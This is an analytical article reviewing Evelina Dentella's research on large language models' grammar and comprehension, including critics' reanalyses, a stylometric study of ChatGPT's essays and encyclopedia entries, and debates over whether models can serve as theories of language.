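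Llama 2 did much better when the critics compared probabilities. They added "Yes" or "No" to the end of each question and measured which version the model gave a higher probability. The correct answer was more probable for all 40 questions, though by a smaller margin with verbs like "kiss". The critics had compared whole sentences in the dispute about grammar, but here they compared the two answers the model had to choose between. A model that always gives the right answer a higher probability should usually produce that answer.

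The critics do not explain why Llama 2 had nevertheless been wrong about a third of the time. Part of the reason may be how the original team asked the questions. The critics infer from the replies that the models could see earlier questions and answers when answering a new one. A model might then take a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong. For that reason, the critics think it pointless to compare the stability of people and models, and they asked o1-mini and GPT-5 each question without showing them the earlier ones.

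The critics also challenged some of the examples of faulty grammaticality judgments that Dentella and her co-authors had used to introduce the study. The critics asked their 120 participants to rate seven of the sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical), and report that people disagreed with the linguists' verdict on six. "More people have been to Russia than I have", which the linguists reject, averaged 4.85. However, the critics put the dividing line at 3.5, and the middle of the scale is 4. With the line at 4, the ratings in the preprint give five disagreements. That is still most of the seven, so ordinary speakers often share the models' "errors" on these sentences.

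### After the critique

The perfect scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 mean that these 40 questions no longer separate people from the leading models. GPT-5 may have seen the questions in training, since Dentella and her co-authors had put them online, but they are simple enough that a capable model would hardly need to. The co-authors' caveat about unlicensed generalizations applies to these scores too. But they had also offered the low scores on this task as support for their claim that the ability to understand meaning cannot arise from statistical inference, and the newer scores remove that support.

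Dentella's group does not seem to have published a reply, although the critics thank Leivada for discussing the work with them. In December 2025, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, by Murphy, Leivada, Dentella and colleagues, tested o3-mini-high, a later OpenAI reasoning model, on problems in syntax but did not repeat the 40 questions.

Leivada and Günther have since studied meaning again, without Dentella. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models, including GPT-5, and 313 people short problems in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he does not mow it. People tend to conclude that he did not get the money. In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven.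 John is not hungry, but people still conclude that there is pizza.

The models were generally accurate about literal meaning but did not draw these further conclusions as people did. Some followed the rules of logic perfectly but went no further, while others interpreted every "if" in the same way. The 2024 complaint was nearly the opposite, that models could not work out what a simple sentence literally meant. In strict logic, neither of Mary's statements settles the question when the condition is false, but the researchers counted only the usual human answer as correct. They would therefore have marked a model wrong for replying "it is impossible to tell", even though that answer is logically correct.

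## Her analysis of ChatGPT's writing and her arguments about what models lack

Critics of Dentella's earlier experiments mostly disputed how her team had asked the questions and marked the answers. For her study of ChatGPT's writing, she collected essays and encyclopedia entries from the model, and her co-authors counted the words and grammatical forms in them, which required neither judgments nor an answer key. This method reveals a model's habits more than its abilities, since a model that never uses the passive may still be able to form it.

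### Essays, encyclopedia entries and small words

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 300 texts in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*. Fifty were argumentative essays by college students who were native English speakers, and 50 were the openings of Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the other 200 on the same topics in November 2023. For half of these, the researchers used a simple prompt, such as "Write a college argumentative essay" on the topic. The results were rather short for measuring style, so they asked for 1,000 words in the other half. For the essays in that half, they also told the model to pretend to be a college student.

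They used stylometry, the statistical study of style, which scholars mostly use to settle disputes about authorship. It relies on function words such as "the", "of" and "not", which depend less on the topic than nouns and verbs do. The researchers took the 27 most common function words and looked for groups whose frequencies rose and fell together. They combined these groups into scales, scored every text on each scale and only then checked who had written each one.

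On the main scale, a random human text would outscore a random ChatGPT text from the 1,000-word set 92% of the time. (This figure and those in the table are calculated from the paper's rank statistics.) Frequent use of "not", "that", "be" and "this" raised a text's score. The only word that clearly lowered it was "and", which ChatGPT used a lot.

The researchers also asked whether ChatGPT changes its style between registers, the varieties of language that suit different situations. The table gives the chance of telling an essay from an encyclopedia entry by the same kind of writer, from the two texts' scores alone. Guessing would give 50%.

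| Writer | Main scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 92–94% |
| ChatGPT, asked for 1,000 words | 52% | 60% |
| ChatGPT, simple request | 93% | 59% |

Dentella and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT varies its style much less than people do. With the 1,000-word prompts, its essays and encyclopedia entries were almost indistinguishable on the main scale. But with the simple request, it separated them nearly as reliably as people did, although the gap between them was smaller than in people's writing. If the wording of a prompt matters this much, two prompts are too few to establish what the model cannot do.

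The researchers deliberately did not test prompts in advance. They warn against "s-hacking", or changing the stimulus until the model passes. Their example is a Turing test in which people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, after the experimenters had chosen their best prompt and told the model to use slang and make spelling mistakes. The warning is reasonable, but an untested prompt can also make a model look worse than it is.

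In a second analysis, they measured 20 grammatical features in the 1,000-word set. On a scale of how densely a text packs information, both kinds of ChatGPT text resembled human Wikipedia articles, so high density alone does not mark a text as non-human. ChatGPT differed from both groups of people on another scale. Its texts had many nominalizations (nouns such as "development", made from verbs or adjectives) and many phrases joined by "and", while the human texts had more adverbs and passives. Earlier researchers had not regularly found this pattern in human writing, which makes it the best evidence in the paper for a trait peculiar to the model. Eighteen of ChatGPT's 50 most frequent words were content words, starting with "ethical", compared with two in the human texts, "people" and "other".

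The authors suggest that ChatGPT favors nouns because verbs, with their tense and mood, make a sentence true or false, and a model cannot check whether the sentence is true. This is not very convincing, since a sentence in the present tense can be as false as one in the past. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the model had not been exposed to the full range of human registers, especially casual conversation.

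Dentella's team tested only one model and do not claim that their results hold for others. Another study, described in University College Cork's *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human*, also found a clear divide between human writing and texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 70B, which makes it less likely that the divide was peculiar to one version. GPT-4's texts were even more uniform than GPT-3.5's. However, the Cork researchers found that each model's texts clustered tightly, while Dentella's team found ChatGPT's texts about as varied as the human writers', which fits poorly with the idea that a model has one stable "fingerprint". Her team's paper is due to appear in *Scientific Reports*, according to the publication list in ICREA's *Evelina Leivada*.

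### Twenty-six prompts for a reasoning model

In their *Biolinguistics* paper of December 2025, Murphy and colleagues again tested a model by asking it questions. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, which OpenAI had released in January, and repeated each one three times. The model could count the r's in "strawberry" and work out whom a pronoun referred to, but it had trouble with sentence structure. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. It also accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", where "glart" is an invented noun and verb and the last word has no role in the sentence. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a surreal but grammatical one.

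Dentella and her colleagues also asked ChatGPT to judge 16 sentences. It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. OpenAI's models of 2022 and early 2023 had instead accepted too many sentences. In another task, ChatGPT had to sort sentences into four levels of acceptability, and it put only one of the ten partially acceptable sentences at the right level.

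The authors conclude that models have reached a limit in combining words into structured meanings, and that more computing power alone will not easily overcome it. That is far too broad a conclusion from 26 prompts to one model. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that they tested no people for comparison. The second limitation matters because people also struggle with centre embedding, the construction in the sentence about the doctor.

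Some of the marking is also doubtful. The authors count "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" as grammatical because Saul could be a prize, perhaps a pet or a robot, but few readers would think of that. When the model offered "Who did who see?" as an ungrammatical sentence, the authors marked the answer wrong. But generative linguists have long used "What did who buy?", which has the same structure, as a standard example of an ungrammatical question.

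There does not seem to be a published reply. The paper mentions contrary results by Gašper Beguš and two colleagues, who found that GPT-4 could recognise ambiguous sentences and that OpenAI's o1 could build centre-embedded ones without being told to.

### The argument against models as theories of language

Over several papers, Dentella and her co-authors argue that children learn a grammar from a modest amount of language, with little correction, and connect words to the world. Models get far more text and more correction but have no such connection. If models learned as people do, they should judge sentences at least as well as people. The tested models did not, so the researchers conclude that models must lack something people have, probably an operation for building the meaning of a sentence from its parts. They also argue that even a model that matched people would not explain human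 language, because the same kind of network could have learned almost any other pattern.

*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* quotes ChatGPT-3.5 as evidence that models learn from examples of bad grammar. In July 2023, the model replied to a question about its training that it had seen both correct and incorrect sentences and had learned from the difference. This is weak evidence, because a model produces an account of its training in the same way as any other text. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) themselves give a reason to distrust such accounts in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*. ChatGPT told them that its knowledge ended in 2021, yet it named Elon Musk, who took over Twitter in 2022, as the company's chief executive. Even if the training text contained many errors, they would count as correction only if something marked them as errors, because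 a program that learns to predict text would otherwise learn to predict the errors too.

People can create a grammar from very little data. Creole languages grew out of the makeshift speech of people with no common language, and a new sign language arose among the Al-Sayyid Bedouin. Google's Bard, by contrast, was based on a model trained on about 1.5 trillion words. A defender of language models can reply that needing more data makes a model an inefficient learner but does not prove it ends up with a different grammar. Researchers can test this by training models on about as much language as a child hears.

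Leivada and colleagues cite one such experiment that supports their side. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on transcripts of speech to children and tested how they formed questions. To turn "The boy who is talking is reading" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. The networks behaved more as if they had learned to move the first "is". But they learned only from text, while a child also sees what people are talking about.

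Dentella and her co-authors argue that a model learns how words are used together but not what they stand for. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen replied to this kind of argument in 2024. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet when they say "elm" they refer to elms, because they learned the word from a community that uses it for those trees. Models also learn their words from texts written by such communities, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer to things. Dentella and her co-authors answer that the words may still mean nothing to the model.

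That answer is a partial concession, because it moves the dispute from reference to understanding. It also leaves open how anyone could find out whether a model understands. The published version of the model-size paper, listed in Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Evelina Leivada*, has a longer title that attributes the models' shortfall to "impenetrable semantic reference". But the experiment collected only grammaticality judgments and did not test reference.

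"Molly kissed Donna" and "Donna kissed Molly" contain the same words, so a reader needs the structure to tell who kissed whom. In the comprehension paper, Dentella and colleagues say they think models lack the operation that combines meanings, which they call a "compositional operator". They compare a fluent model to a painter who can reproduce a woman's face from photographs but does not know her.

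One reply is that a network might learn this operation without anyone building it in. GPT-5's perfect score on the 40 comprehension questions is consistent with that, but does not show how the model reached its answers. Murphy and colleagues would accept a learned operation only if researchers could find the structure inside the network and manipulate it. This standard is reasonable for a claim about how a model works, but high for a claim that it understands a sentence, since nobody applies it to people.

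There is also some evidence that building structure into a model helps. Laurent Sartran and colleagues did this in Transformer Grammars, and performance improved. This suggests that a built-in operation is useful, but Dentella's argument requires a stronger claim.

The last step of the argument does not depend on test scores. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate practically any function, so Murphy and colleagues compare language models to a Fourier series, which can reproduce almost any curve as a sum of waves. A good fit does not show what produced the curve, and they argue that a network's success in learning English likewise does not explain why people speak languages like English and not some other kind.

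But the proofs concern what a network could represent with the right settings, not what it will learn from a given set of texts. If networks learn some kinds of language more easily than others, researchers can compare those differences with people's. The evidence is mixed. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found in 2020 that a network learned agreement between words even when they altered its English training text to follow unnatural rules. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues found that small GPT-2 models had more trouble learning "impossible" versions of English than English itself.

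Some defenders even call the code behind a model a theory, because it makes every assumption explicit. Müller replies in *Large Language Models* that a network may accept possible structures and reject impossible ones without our learning why. That seems right, because a trained network can be evidence for or against a theory of language, but someone still has to state the theory.

### What would make a language model a scientific model

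*Quo Vadis* became a chapter of Mendívil-Giró's *Artificial Knowledge of Language* (2026). In it, Leivada and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science. A scientific model involves a target, something that represents the target, the information this representation provides and a person who uses it. The model is informative only if what the user learns about it also holds for the target. They argue that this inference fails for language models, because companies keep the training data secret and the models make mistakes that no person would. For example, ChatGPT did not accept a sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks, apparently because it interpreted the socks as part of the breakfast.

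The secrecy is a problem with commercial products, and researchers can avoid it by using open models. The mistakes are mostly single replies from 2023, and according to the book's list of figures, newer versions of ChatGPT had passed one of the tests shown by July 2025.

The chapter's more lasting contribution is its account of what would change the authors' minds. They would consider language models more relevant to linguistic theory if a model predicted that one type of sentence was harder to understand than another, no existing theory gave reason to expect this, and people then did find it harder. In 2023 the authors knew of no such case, and they proposed calling the systems "corpus models" until the systems captured the basic properties of syntax.

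Dentella's arguments are not a rejection of computer models in linguistics. According to her biography in the book, she is a postdoctoral researcher at Pavia who studies "the role of computational models in advancing our understanding of human grammars".

### Statements about the use of AI

Dentella has published her warnings about the use of AI with co-authors. In the comprehension paper, they note that people already use language models for clinical assistance and legal support, and ask how errors in basic understanding might affect the answers. They discuss medicine in more detail. Chatbots answer almost any question, possibly including a doctor's, and often give no sign of doubt, so people may take a fluent answer as proof of understanding. Dentella and her co-authors call such answers "patchwork in disguise", but accept that the models can be useful and say that a realistic view of the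 models' limits would help make them safer.

Their experiment supports the warning only indirectly. They asked who had kissed or deceived whom rather than asking for a diagnosis, and they cite other research in which models answered medical questions very accurately. A model that confuses the people in a short text could also confuse them in a medical history or a witness statement, but nobody can estimate from these 40 questions how often that would happen.

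Dentella does not seem to have made any public statement of her own on AI risk or regulation. The closest she comes is in the introduction to the authorship study, where she and Leivada write that evidence of a model's limited ability to adapt its style would be useful to policy makers who regulate generative AI in education and elsewhere.
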